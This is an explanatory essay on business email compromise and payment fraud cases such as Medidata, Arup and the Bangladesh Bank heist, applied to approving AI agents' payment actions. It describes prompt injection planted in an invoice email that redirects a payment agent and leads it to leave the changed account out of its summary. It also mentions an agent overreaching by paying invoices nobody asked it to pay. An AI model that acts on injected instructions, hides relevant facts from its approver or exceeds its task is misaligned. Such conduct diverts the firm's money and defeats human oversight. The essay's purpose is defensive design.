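# What payment fraud and business email compromise teach about approving AI agent actions

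## How payments are approved and how they are diverted

Payment approval is the step at which a person or system consents to a payment before the money leaves the account. Companies and banks have for decades built checks into this step, such as a phone call to confirm unusual instructions, a code sent to the payer's phone, a second signature above a certain amount, or a screen showing the payee and the sum. The checks exist because a criminal who can get an honest employee to consent doesn't need to break into the bank. More recently, AI agents, which are language models that act for a user through tools such as email, files and payment services, have begun to send people requests to approve payments and many other actions. Developers have borrowed a good deal from payment approval in designing these requests.

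The *requester* is whoever asks for the payment or other action, and the *approver* is whoever must consent before it goes ahead. Either can be a person or software.

### One invoice, handled twice

Suppose a building firm owes its scaffolding supplier $48,200. An email arrives with the supplier's invoice attached. It says the supplier has changed banks and asks the firm to pay into the new account.

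In an accounts department, the email is the request. A clerk then checks it. She finds the purchase order, confirms with the site that the scaffolding went up, compares the amounts and types the new account number into the supplier's record. The finance manager approves the payment, most likely from a list where this invoice is one of forty. Finally, the firm releases the payment by sending the instruction to its bank, which moves the money.

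Suppose a criminal wrote the line about the new bank. Almost everything the clerk compared is still true: the scaffolding went up, the firm owes the money, and the amount matches to the dollar. Only the account number is false, and the purchase order doesn't list one. The manager sees a familiar name and an expected sum. The firm may learn of the loss only when the real supplier asks about its money, and by then recovery is uncertain. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the bureau's recovery team tried to freeze stolen transfers in 3,900 cases in 2025 and caught $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved, or 58%. That rate leaves out cases in which the team had no transfer to pursue.

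An AI agent can process the same invoice if the firm connects it to the company inbox, the supplier records and the bank's payment service. The agent opens the email, reads the invoice, finds the purchase order, copies the new account number into the supplier's record and prepares a payment. It does this through *tool calls*, the exact machine instructions that an agent issues to other software. The tool call for the payment would specify a transfer, a payee, an account number and the amount 48,200.00. Before that call runs, the software holds it and shows the finance manager a question such as "Pay the June scaffolding invoice, $48,200?" When the manager taps to approve, the bank moves the money according to the tool call, regardless of what the question said.

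With an agent, the process still has a request, a check, an approval and a release. But the agent now makes the request and does the clerk's checking, so the manager depends on a single system for both the request and the facts needed to judge it.

In *SoK*, a survey of security in commerce by AI agents, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "autonomous financial agent" for systems that plan and execute transactions without human approval of each one. They call tools that wait for a person's confirmation "co-pilots". Their scale of autonomy has four levels. At the lowest, people take every action themselves. At the second they approve only exceptions, at the third they review from time to time, and at the highest they only set goals and limits. Approval of individual payments belongs to the lower end of that scale, and a firm that moves up it gives up that check.

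The agent handling this invoice may believe the email, as the clerk did. Or the criminal may have planted a *prompt injection* in the email, which is text placed in material an agent reads that the agent follows as if it were an instruction. This is possible because a language model takes in its user's orders and the contents of an email as one run of text, with nothing that reliably marks which words carry authority. An agent whose behaviour an outsider has redirected, by this or any other means, is a *compromised agent*. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, asked for advice in January on securing agents and warned that they may be open to hijacking. Mao and colleagues treat an unauthorised transaction that starts with an injected prompt as a basic case of a problem spreading from the model to payments. An agent can also do damage with no outsider involved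 through *overreach*, which is an action that goes beyond what the user asked for. For instance, it might settle two other open invoices that nobody had asked it to pay.

An approver can rely more on a deceived clerk's answers than on a compromised agent's. The clerk has the wrong account number but is still trying to serve the firm, so if the manager asks whether anything about the invoice was unusual, she will mention the new bank. A compromised agent may follow an instruction in the planted text to leave the new bank out of its summary.

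### Who is asking, whether they may, and what the payer wants

"The manager approved it" can mean several things. An approval can settle who is asking, which is *authentication*. It can settle whether they may ask for this, which is *authorisation*. Or it can settle whether this payment is what the rightful payer wants, which is a matter of *intent*. For the $48,200 the questions look like this:

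| Question | Accounts department | AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authentication | Did the supplier write the email? Is it the clerk who entered the payment, and the manager who approved it? | Did the firm's own agent issue the tool call? Is it the manager who tapped the screen? |
| Authorisation | Is this an approved supplier? May this manager approve sums of this size? | Has the firm let the agent prepare payments of this kind and size? |
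| Intent | Does the firm want $48,200 to go to this account? | Does the firm want $48,200 to go to this account? |

The intent row is the same in both columns, and intent is the hardest to verify. Payment systems are good at verifying that the manager's login is hers and that the sum is under her limit. They infer from her click that she wants the money to go to that account, and this inference is only as reliable as her understanding of what she clicked on.

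A payment involves more than one request. The supplier asks the firm for payment, and then the clerk asks the manager for approval. Firms tend to protect the clerk's request with passwords and limits, while the supplier's arrives by ordinary email. The clerk's request can therefore be genuine even though the request she is passing on is fraudulent. The same can happen with an AI agent. The agent asking the manager for approval can be the firm's own, with its credentials and permissions unchanged, and still be acting on a fraudulent email. It will pass authentication and authorisation checks that cover only the agent itself.

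*From Insight to Action*, a FedPayments Improvement paper by the Federal Reserve's payments-security staff, sorts diverted business payments in a way that closely fits these questions, though it uses different words. The criminal deceives an authorised user into sending funds, pretends to be the authorised user, or tries to get added to the account as an authorised party. Deceiving the user is an attack on intent. Pretending to be the user defeats authentication. Getting added to the account corrupts authorisation, because as far as the bank can tell, the criminal then has permission. A remedy for one of these attacks may do nothing against the others; a stronger login, for example, would not have prevented the loss of the $48,200.

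### Business email compromise

The scaffolding fraud is a case of *business email compromise*, in which a criminal impersonates a business contact, or takes over the contact's email, to redirect or trigger a payment. The FBI now also applies the term to schemes that use phone numbers and virtual meetings. An early FBI warning, *Business E-mail Compromise*, set out the main forms, which have changed little since.

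In the fake-executive form, an employee who handles transfers gets an urgent instruction that seems to come from the chief financial officer or someone of similar rank. The criminals research their targets. The FBI noted that they kept the sums close to what the business normally paid, and that the emails tended to coincide with the executive's travel dates. In a variant, someone posing as a lawyer demands speed and secrecy, often near the end of the working day or week.

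In the fake-supplier form of the fraud, the attacker writes from an address that resembles the supplier's and says the supplier's bank account has changed. Nacha, which runs the rules for US bank-to-bank transfers, cites a survey in *Business Email Compromise Attempts Rose Sharply in 2025, Report Finds* (2026) in which 85% of organisations had received spoofed emails and more than half had seen domains that differed from a real one by a letter or two. A careful reader can sometimes catch these imitations.

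Careful reading helps much less when a criminal has taken over the supplier's real mailbox, because the address is genuine and the criminal can study past invoices before writing a new one. The same survey by the Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2026), a US society of corporate treasury and finance staff, found that 39% of organisations had received genuine emails that fraudsters had intercepted. One respondent described a scammer who took over a key vendor's mailbox and sent false invoices, which the company processed "in the normal way with all approval steps". The scammer also asked for a change of bank details, and the new details were in the system before the treasury department could confirm them. This is a single anonymous comment that gives no sum, so it shows only that such fraud happens. Still, the case matches the invented invoice almost exactly, and the approvers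 need not have broken a rule.

Sometimes someone outside the approval process stops a diverted payment. According to the FBI, in March 2025 a buyer in Missouri received wire instructions for over $1.3 million in a compromised email from a "title company", the firm that handles a property's closing. The FBI got the receiving account frozen. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Unlike the city, the receiving bank had already been warned about the account, so it queried the wire with the sending bank, which recalled it.

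The FBI report, published in April 2026, puts reported losses from business email compromise at about $3.05 billion in 2025, up from $2.77 billion in 2024. Only investment fraud cost victims more in 2025. The losses came from 24,768 complaints, an average of roughly $123,000 each. The true total is presumably larger, because these figures include only what victims chose to report. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024), which also counts filings from financial institutions, puts "exposed" losses worldwide at $55.5 billion between October 2013 and December 2023.

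Criminals' use of AI accounts for very little of the recorded losses. The FBI tagged 135 of the 2025 complaints as AI-related, with losses of $30.3 million, or about 1% of the total. But the tag means only that a complaint mentions AI, and someone who receives a well-written email usually can't tell whether a model wrote it. Treasurers are also unsure about fake voices and video. In AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes, Payments Fraud Is Only Getting More Sophisticated* (2026), 6% of respondents reported a confirmed deepfake incident and 40% did not know whether they had had one. The 1% figure is probably too low, and there is no good way to estimate from the complaints by how much.

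Unlike the FBI's totals, the treasurers' survey measures how many organisations criminals reach. AFP's *Over 75% of US Firms Experienced Payments Fraud in 2025* (2026) reports that 74% of organisations experienced business email compromise in 2025, up from 63% a year earlier, according to Nacha. AFP surveyed 465 treasury practitioners in January 2026, drawn from its members and prospective members. The survey covers attempts as well as thefts, so the 74% doesn't measure how often the fraud succeeds.

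### The checks, and what they rest on

*Out-of-band verification* means confirming a request over a channel separate from the one it arrived on. A *callback* is one form of this, in which the clerk phones the supposed requester on a number already on file. Before paying the $48,200, she would call the supplier on the number in last year's contract and ask about the new bank. The FBI was already advising firms to agree on the second channel early in the relationship, outside email, and to use previously known numbers. A number in the suspicious email may belong to the criminal.

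*Dual approval* requires two or more people to consent before a payment goes out. FedPayments Improvement says it adds a layer of verification and creates a pause in which someone may spot the fraud. How much verification it adds depends on what the second person looks at. A director who reads the same line on the same list as the finance manager sees the same familiar name and expected sum.

Of the firms AFP surveyed, 94% verify transfer requests by calling an authorised contact on a number from official records, and 94% require senior sign-off above a threshold. More respondents rated the callback very effective (63%) than the sign-off (52%). Yet among organisations that experienced payments fraud of any kind, 48% of the smaller ones and 66% of those with at least $1 billion in revenue lost money. Firms with a callback policy may not always make the call, and the published figures do not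 show whether the firms that lost money had carried out their checks on the payments in question.

When these checks work, it is partly because of facts about people. The real supplier can be reached by telephone and knows its own account number. A criminal who has taken over the supplier's mailbox still does not control its bookkeeper. Two managers judge a request separately, so a story that fools one may not fool the other. If the requester is an AI agent, it is not obvious whom the finance manager should call. The agent did send the request, and if she asks it to confirm, the answer comes from the same model reading the same email. A second agent built on that model might well be fooled by the same sentence. Other checks seem to depend much less on who is asking. For example, comparing the account number in the tool call with the one on last year's contract does not depend on the requester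 at all. Which checks, then, rely on facts about people that are not true of a model?

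## Approvers deceived by impersonators: the Medidata and Arup transfers

In September 2014, a thief used a few emails and a phone call to get a transfer through dual approval at Medidata, a company that provides cloud services to clinical-trial researchers. Dual approval ought to be a strong check, since a criminal has to deceive two or more people instead of one, but three employees took part in sending $4,770,226 to an account the thief had chosen. Medidata later sued its insurer over the loss, so a court record shows who received which message. Judge Carter (2017) gives the fullest account in *Medidata Solutions, Inc. v. Federal Insurance Co*.

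### The Medidata wire

That summer, Medidata had told its finance staff that it might soon acquire another company and instructed them "to be prepared to assist with significant transactions on an urgent basis". On 16 September an accounts-payable employee named Evans, who processed travel and entertainment expenses, received an email that appeared to come from Medidata's president. The sender wrote that an acquisition was close and strictly confidential, that a lawyer called Michael Meyer would contact her, and that she should give his demands her full attention. Evans replied that she would make it a priority.

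A man calling himself Meyer phoned the same day and demanded a wire transfer, saying there was no time for a cheque. Evans told him she needed an email from the president requesting the transfer, and approval from Chin, a vice president, and Schwartz, the director of revenue. These conditions were sensible, but by naming them she also told the caller what he still had to forge. All three employees then received an email that seemed to be from the president. It read "I already spoke with Alicia, she will file the wire," with a request for the two men to sign off. Evans logged on to the bank's website and entered the account details Meyer had given her, then Schwartz and Chin logged on and approved the payment.

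The forgery was hard to see because an email carries two sender addresses, one used in delivery and one displayed to the recipient. The recipients saw the president's address but never the thief's real one, which was used in delivery. Medidata used Gmail, which matched the displayed address to the company's employee profiles and added the president's full name and photograph. To the recipients, the photograph must have looked like confirmation from the company's own system, but Gmail had added it solely on the basis of an address the thief supplied.

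Evans relied on two emails and a phone call. Chin and Schwartz had the group email, where they also read that Evans was already dealing with the matter. All of this apparent agreement came from the thief, and nobody had asked the president. The bank could verify that three Medidata employees had logged on and consented.

Two days later Meyer asked for another transfer. Evans entered it and Schwartz approved it. But Chin thought the email's "Reply To" address looked suspicious, and he spoke to Evans. She wrote a new email to the president, who told them he had requested neither transfer.

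Careful reading mattered, since the forged email itself made Chin suspicious, but the president's answer settled the question. The employees got that answer because Evans started a new message, which went to the president's own mailbox. A reply would have gone to the "Reply To" address, which presumably belonged to the thief. Starting a new message was still a weaker check than a phone call, because if the thief had taken over the president's mailbox, as criminals sometimes do with suppliers' mailboxes, the thief could have answered Evans too.

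Federal Insurance refused to cover the loss, arguing in part that Medidata's employees had authorised the wire, so the company had known of it and consented. Carter rejected this, writing that the consent "was only obtained by trick" and that "larceny by trick is still larceny". In *Medidata Solutions Inc. v. Federal Insurance Company* (2018), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the award of about $5.84 million in damages and interest, relying only on the policy's computer-fraud clause and leaving the consent argument undecided. Both rulings interpret one insurance policy, so they don't establish a general rule about deceived payers. But they illustrate how a company's approval records can be complete and accurate without showing whether it wanted to make the payment.

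### How much three approvals are worth

A simple calculation shows how much protection a company loses when its approvers share their evidence. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that each of three approvers misses a fraud with probability p = 0.3. If their errors are independent, all three miss it with probability p³ = 0.027, so the fraud gets through 2.7% of the time.

Now suppose that in a share c of cases the three judge from one source and are right or wrong together. In those cases three approvers are no better than one, and the fraud gets through with probability p. In the remaining cases they are independent, as before. The overall probability that all three miss the fraud is then

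c·p + (1 − c)·p³

If c is 0.8, this comes to 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.027 = 0.2454, or about 24.5%. That is nine times the 2.7% for independent approvers and not much lower than the 30% for a single approver.

Adding more approvers barely changes this. The term c·p doesn't depend on how many there are, so with these numbers no number of approvers brings the failure rate below 24%. Giving one of the three a separate source helps much more. Suppose one approver always checks with someone the criminal cannot impersonate. That approver still misses 30% of frauds, but independently of the other two. Those two both miss the fraud 25.8% of the time, so all three miss it 0.258 × 0.3 = 7.7% of the time.

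| Illustrative arrangement | Chance that the fraud gets through |
| --- | --- |
| One approver | 30% |
| Three approvers who share a source in 80% of cases | 24.5% |
| Five approvers who share a source in 80% of cases | 24.0% |
| Three approvers, one of whom always has a separate source | 7.7% |
| Three fully independent approvers | 2.7% |

The model is crude because it assumes that people who look at the same evidence always reach the same verdict. At Medidata, Schwartz approved the 18 September request but Chin questioned it, so adding approvers who share a source still has some value. But I expect many companies are closer to the second row of the table than the last, because the usual way to get a second approval is to forward the same request to another person.

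### Faked colleagues at Arup, a faked chief executive at Ferrari

An approver can also mistake one source for several. In mid-January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based engineering and design firm, received a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The employee had doubts at first, according to Fortune (2024), but put them aside. He joined a video conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. He then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over about a week, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. The transfers totaled HK$200 million, or about US$25.6 million.

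A police superintendent told reporters, "Everyone you see is fake," according to Kong in *‘Everyone looked real’*. The scammers had taken video and audio of the real people from YouTube and used deepfake software to imitate their voices, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). The fraudster had recorded the meeting in advance and did not interact with the employee, according to the Hong Kong Government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, so the call was less sophisticated than early descriptions might suggest. The fraudster gave the instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining payment instructions by instant message.

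The video call added no independent evidence, because the invitation came from the same person as the suspicious message. A video call can feel like out-of-band verification because it is a different medium from email, and most people would trust a colleague's face over an email address. The number of people on this call added no independent evidence either. If the employee reasoned that several colleagues couldn't all be wrong, he was counting one forger several times. In the formula, c was close to 1.

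Arup said it couldn't give details while the police were investigating, so it is unclear whether anyone else had to approve the transfers. According to an alert from the Macao Government, staff discovered the deception only when they contacted the company's headquarters. They could have done so before the first transfer, or on any day during the week of transfers.

An attempt on Ferrari in July of the same year began in much the same way. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) describes WhatsApp messages to an executive that appeared to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, but were sent from an unfamiliar number. The sender mentioned a big acquisition, told the executive to be ready to sign a non-disclosure agreement and asked for "utmost discretion". A phone call followed, in a convincing imitation of Vigna's voice and southern Italian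 accent. The caller said that he was using a different number because the matter was confidential and that the deal required a currency-hedge transaction.

The executive noticed that the caller's intonation was slightly mechanical. "Sorry, Benedetto, but I need to identify you," he said. He asked for the title of the book that Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

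That question produced evidence from outside the criminal's control, which the Arup employee never had. Public recordings had supplied Vigna's voice and accent, but they presumably contained nothing about a private book recommendation. The question also required a live answer, which a recording like the one used against Arup can't give. Hong Kong's police now similarly advise people to test a caller through the content of the conversation, ask the person on screen to turn their head, and confirm any request for money by telephone.

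I wouldn't put too much weight on one success. Bloomberg saw the messages, but the account relies on unnamed people familiar with the episode, and Ferrari declined to comment. The executive was already suspicious when he asked. A shared secret also works only if criminals can't read it, and if Vigna had recommended the book by email, a criminal with access to either mailbox might have known the answer.

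### Authority, urgency and secrecy

All three impostors put pressure on their targets by posing as a senior officer. Asking a boss for proof of identity is awkward because it can look like an accusation. The Ferrari executive apologised before asking. A company can make this easier by requiring proof from everyone, including the chief executive, so that an employee who asks for it is following the rules.

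Urgency leaves the approver less time to look for other evidence. At Medidata, "Meyer" ruled out a cheque because it was too slow, and the appeal court noted that the employees made the transfer on the day the emails arrived. But urgency can't fully explain these frauds, since the Arup payments went on for about a week.

Of these pressures, secrecy seems to me the most damaging to dual approval, because it discourages an approver from talking to the people who could contradict the story. It also gives the victim a reason to accept oddities, such as the Ferrari caller's unfamiliar number. The same caller's messages claimed that Italy's market regulator and stock exchange already knew about the deal, which would have suggested that other people had looked at it and were satisfied.

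Experiments with simulated phishing emails don't show that authority and urgency work reliably by themselves. For *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues sent more than 13,000 such emails to over 1,300 employees of 20 European companies and labelled each template by the cues it used. A warning about an unusual sign-in, labelled both urgent and authoritative, deceived 2.9% of recipients. A request to update personal information for the HR department, labelled authoritative but not urgent, deceived 10.8%. The templates also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of urgency. In its review of earlier research, *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) notes that the effects of such techniques vary across populations and workplaces.

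How well a message fits the recipient's work may matter more. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), security staff at a US financial technology firm rated phishing emails using a scale from NIST, the US standards institute. An email counts as harder to detect if it has fewer visible errors and is closer to what employees normally receive. Recipients clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails and 15.0% of the hard ones. The Medidata email was hard by this standard, because it had the president's name and photograph and described an acquisition that finance staff had been told to expect.

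### Whether training helps

Many firms respond to these frauds by training their staff to recognise them. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how well this works. It analyses a randomised trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The health system randomly assigned the employees to five groups and sent them simulated phishing emails in eight monthly rounds in 2023. An employee failed a round by clicking the link in that month's email. In four of the groups, employees who clicked saw a training page, which was either static or interactive, and either general or adapted to the email they had just received. In the control group, employees who clicked saw only an error page.

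On average, the failure rate in the training groups was 1.7 percentage points lower than in the control group. After adjusting for differences such as which emails people received, the researchers estimated a relative reduction of 9.5%. The effect is statistically significant but small compared with the differences between emails. 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had failed at least once. Staff also had to take a security course every year, and those who had completed it recently did no better than those who had completed it long before.

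The average is low partly because people received so little training. Employees who didn't click never saw a training page, and over half of the visits to those pages ended within ten seconds. Among employees given interactive lessons, those who had completed one were 19% less likely to fail later than those who hadn't. The lesson may have caused the difference, or conscientious people may be more likely both to finish lessons and to read their email carefully. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because they found no such benefit among people who completed static pages, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out the second.

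Companies that sell training have objected. In *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, Grimes replied for KnowBe4, which supplied the medical centre's annual course. He acknowledged his bias, called such studies limited and "sub-optimal", and said that his company's customers typically see click rates fall from more than 30% to under 5% when they train and test staff at least monthly. His figures cover far more organisations than the trial does, but they lack an untrained comparison group, and a customer's click rate can also fall because the test emails got easier or careless employees left. The medical centre was also already sending simulated phishing emails about once a month. Grimes makes a stronger argument that technical filters also let attacks through, so employees will keep receiving some of them.

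Proofpoint's *Training Efficacy* is a more interesting reply, because Proofpoint ran the platform used in the trial and largely accepts the results. It argues that people learn little from watching videos or reading pages, and that firms should instead use interactive exercises within a day of the mistake. The 19% figure is consistent with this. But employees in the trial completed less than a quarter of their interactive sessions, and nobody knows whether those who didn't finish would have benefited from doing so. Proofpoint also attributes the 1.7-point reduction to annual training, but the reduction came from the pages shown after a click.

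Other studies have had mixed results. At the companies that Tóth and colleagues studied, training was compulsory, and employees who fell for an email had to complete a short course before going back to work. The rate of successful attacks halved within six months. The researchers compared it with the rate at the same companies in January, before the training began. No employee received the same template twice, and templates deceived anywhere from 0% to 36% of recipients, so a change in the mix of emails could account for some of the improvement.

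Rozema and Davis randomly assigned 12,511 employees to lectures, lectures with exercises, or no training, and found that training had no significant effect on clicking or reporting. But their untrained group had only 462 people. At a click rate of around 10%, chance alone could shift that group's click rate by nearly three percentage points in either direction, so the study could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one at UC San Diego Health.

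Some training may even backfire. Hydari and colleagues analysed 17 phishing simulations at a university and estimated that clicking on one email, and seeing the page that followed, raised the chance of clicking on the next by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Pages that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious mail largely removed the effect. Hydari and colleagues suggest that a mistake with no consequences can embolden people. Dawkins and Haney (2026), in *Beyond the Click*, still describe the value of simulated phishing as "hotly-debated".

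All of these experiments tested whether people click on links or give away information, which is a different task from approving a wire of several million dollars. A finance director presumably takes more care over such a wire than a nurse takes over an email about vacation policy. For a rough sense of scale, suppose training lowered each approver's chance of missing a fraud by the same 1.7 points, from 30% to 28.3%. With three approvers who share a source 80% of the time, the chance of the fraud succeeding would fall from 24.5% to 23.1%. Giving one of them a separate source instead lowered it to 7.7%. Training is probably worth having if it is cheap, but I don't think it can compensate for approvers all relying on the same email.

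### Signed requests and shared summaries

An impersonator only had to copy the email address of Medidata's president to make Gmail display his photograph. A company can better protect an AI agent's requests from impersonation by giving the agent a signed credential. Software acting for the agent holds a secret key and uses it to digitally sign each request. The payment system checks the signature against a matching public key before showing the request to an approver. An outsider who has only copied the agent's name can't produce a valid signature.

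Email has partial equivalents in SPF, DKIM and DMARC, which Rozema and Davis mention. These standards verify that a message came unaltered from an authorised mail system. They work less well as proof of a person's identity, because a criminal can register a lookalike domain and pass the checks for that domain. A company can verify its own agents more easily, since it can keep a list of their keys and reject every request that isn't signed with one of them.

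Signed credentials should therefore prevent much impersonation, if nobody steals the keys. But a signature shows only which agent sent a request and that nobody changed it on the way. A compromised agent can still send a correctly signed request to pay a criminal. The Ferrari question would not help either, because a compromised agent is still the user's agent and could name the book if it had access to the user's messages.

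The company might then add a second reviewer. Suppose the agent summarizes a payment as "June scaffolding invoice, matches the purchase order, existing supplier." If the finance manager and then the director approve it based only on that summary, both approvals depend on a single source, as they did at Medidata. Replacing the director with another AI model doesn't change this if the model is also given only the summary.

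The summary may be worse evidence than the forged email. Chin could see a suspicious "Reply To" address, and the Ferrari executive could see an unfamiliar number and hear an odd intonation. An agent that condenses an email into one line will usually leave out such details, even when it is working properly and no one has planted instructions. It may still convey the pressure to act, such as by reporting that the chief executive needs the payment made by noon.

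The director should therefore see something that the agent didn't write, such as the account number in last year's contract. The supplier's current record would not help, because the agent copied the new account number into that record when it processed the invoice.

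## Confirming changed bank details: callbacks and account-name checks

Suppliers sometimes change banks, which makes the account details in last year's contract out of date, and an honest email announcing the change looks much like a fraudulent one. A finance manager who sees that the $48,200 is going to an account that isn't in the contract knows that something has changed, but not whether the supplier changed it. To find out, her clerk can phone the supplier, or the banks can check whose name is on the new account.

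### A callback, step by step

Calling a number already on file is only part of a thorough callback. For the scaffolding invoice, the whole procedure might go like this:

1. The clerk holds the payment and leaves the old account number in the supplier's record until she has finished the call. Once a false number is in the record, every later invoice from the criminal will match it.
2. She takes the phone number from a document older than the request, such as the contract. The supplier's current record is a worse source if staff update it on the strength of emails, because a patient criminal can change the phone number in one email and the bank account in the next.
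3. She asks for a named person who would know the answer, such as the supplier's bookkeeper, and preferably not the person whose name is on the email. A receptionist might say "I think we did change banks" just to be helpful.
4. She asks the bookkeeper to read out the new account number and compares it with the one in the email. "Have you changed banks?" is a weaker question. A criminal who intercepts a genuine notice needs to alter only the digits, and the bookkeeper would then truthfully answer yes.
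5. She writes down the number she dialled, where she found it, whom she spoke to and what they read out. The manager can then see that the call took place, and would notice if the phone number had come from the email.

Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* also recommends that two people approve any change to payment details, and that business contacts agree on a code word in advance. A code word checks a person's identity, as the question about the book did at Ferrari, but nobody has to improvise it.

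A confirmation is useful only if fraudulent requests rarely get one. Suppose a firm receives 1,000 notices of changed bank details, of which 200 are fraudulent. If suppliers confirm 95% of the genuine changes and carelessly confirm 1% of the false ones, the firm receives 760 correct confirmations and 2 wrong ones. A confirmation therefore lowers the chance that a notice is fraudulent from 20% to about 0.3%.

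Now suppose the clerk dials the number printed in each email, and the criminals who answer confirm 95% of the false changes. She hears 760 correct confirmations and 190 wrong ones. The chance of fraud after a yes is 190 out of 950, or 20%, which is what it was before she picked up the phone. In general,

odds that the request is genuine after a yes = odds before × P(yes if genuine) / P(yes if fraudulent)

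The last fraction is 95 when she calls the supplier and 1 when she calls the criminal. A call to the wrong number is arguably worse than no call, because the firm now has a record that somebody checked.

### When nobody calls, or the wrong person answers

The simplest failure is that nobody makes the call. In *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union*, Judge Niemeyer (2025) describes a fraud that closely resembles the invented scaffolding invoice. In October 2018 Studco, a metal fabricator in New York State, received an email that appeared to come from Olympic Steel, its supplier for more than nine years. The sender wrote that Olympic had changed banks. A Studco account specialist replied, "Yes please send the new bank info to me," and received details of an account at 1st Advantage, a credit union in Virginia. Studco then sent four payments totalling $558,868.71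 to that account.

Studco did not verify the change, although the emails looked suspicious in several ways. They were badly punctuated and came from Olysteel.net, while the real company used Olysteel.com. Olympic was based in Ohio, but the phone number in the signature was in western New York and the one in the attached bank instructions was in Connecticut. The new account was at a local credit union in Virginia, and nobody seems to have asked why an Ohio steel company would bank there.

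Calling either of those phone numbers might only have reached the thieves. Emailing Olympic to confirm would also have been risky, because the thieves had hacked Studco's email system. Calling a number Studco had used in the previous nine years would very likely have stopped the fraud before the first payment. The credit union first heard of the scam from Studco's president on 21 November, about seven weeks after the first email. Studco recovered none of the money and paid Olympic's four invoices again.

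Callbacks make voice cloning less useful to a criminal because the clerk chooses the number, so the criminal must find a way to answer it, for instance by taking over the supplier's phone number. An accomplice in the supplier's accounts department could answer without any technology and would know the code word. The clerk could therefore also confirm the change with a second person at the supplier, ideally one who doesn't handle payments.

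The supplier's bookkeeper could also be honestly mistaken. If someone posing as the supplier's bank told her that the company's account had moved, she might read out the false number in good faith, and it would match the email. A callback establishes only what the supplier's staff believe about their bank account. They are normally right, but a criminal can deceive a supplier as well as a customer.

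### Bangladesh Bank: queries that went to the thieves' side

A query can also fail because criminals control the system used to send it. In February 2016 hackers tried to steal $951 million from an account that Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Das and Spicer of Reuters reconstructed how the two institutions tried and failed to reach each other.

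The hackers sent their orders over SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange payment instructions. They had obtained the credentials of a SWIFT operator at Bangladesh Bank, so the orders came from the bank's own computers and passed authentication. A criminal complaint from the U.S. Department of Justice, which links the theft to North Korean hackers, calls the messages "real but fraudulent".

The first order reached New York just before 10 a.m. on Thursday 4 February. It was evening in Dhaka, and the Bangladeshi weekend began the next day. Another 34 orders followed within four hours. The New York Fed rejected all 35 because they didn't name the intermediary banks that would pass the money on. The hackers corrected the format and resent the orders, and five went through automatically, for a total of $101 million.

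These orders were unusual for the bank. In the previous eight months, Bangladesh Bank had sent 285 payment instructions, fewer than two per working day, and none had been to an individual, according to a source close to the bank. Most of the new orders were to individuals. *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million* (Bentley, 2016) reports that, according to a Reuters source, the false names on the four orders that cost the bank its money also appeared on some of the orders the Fed blocked. But the Fed had no system for spotting unusual payments as they arrived, and typically looked for them the following day.

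Fed staff did have doubts, and at the end of Thursday they sent Bangladesh Bank a query over SWIFT about 12 of the payments. It was nearly 4 a.m. in Dhaka, and the hackers had installed malware that disabled the printer for SWIFT messages. When a joint director, Zubair Bin Huda, found the printer tray empty on Friday morning, he suspected a fault. "We thought it was a common problem just like any other day," he said in a police complaint described by Insurance Journal (2016). He left at about 11:15. Later that day the Fed sent two more queries over SWIFT, one of them about four payments it had already made. It did not try to reach Dhaka any other way.

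Bangladesh Bank's staff managed to print the messages at about 12:30 p.m. on Saturday, when it was already the weekend in New York. They sent three emails to an address on the Fed's website, then tried telephone and fax numbers, but the Fed monitored all of these only during weekday business hours. They got SWIFT working again on Monday, and that evening, New York time, the Fed told them it had alerted the intermediary banks. Most of the money had already gone through bank accounts in Manila and into the casino industry. When the receiving bank put the accounts on hold, they contained $68,305.

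| Outcome | Orders | Amount | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requested | 35 | $951 million | |
| Stopped in New York | 30 | $850 million | Sanctions review, with the word "Jupiter" as the main alarm |
| Paid, then returned | 1 | $20 million | A misspelled name |
| Paid and almost all withdrawn | 4 | $81 million | Nobody stopped them in time |

In both rows where money was saved, it was saved by accident. The Manila accounts were at a branch in Jupiter Street, and Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. The match led Fed staff to look more closely. A person familiar with the Fed's handling called it a "total fluke". The four payments to Manila also contained the word "Jupiter", but the Fed had made them before anyone reviewed them.

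Hackers were sending $20 million to a supposed charity in Sri Lanka, but they misspelled "foundation" as "fundation". The error saved Bangladesh from losing this money too because, according to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*, it prompted the intermediary Deutsche Bank and the Sri Lankan bank to contact Bangladesh Bank.

The Fed's query was sensible, and it would have worked if it had gone to someone's telephone instead of the system that had produced the orders, and if someone had been on duty to answer. The Fed has since set up a 24-hour hotline for its roughly 250 account holders, according to Das and Spicer's source. The hotline would have helped Bangladesh Bank reach the Fed on Saturday, but it would not have helped the Fed reach Dhaka on Thursday night.

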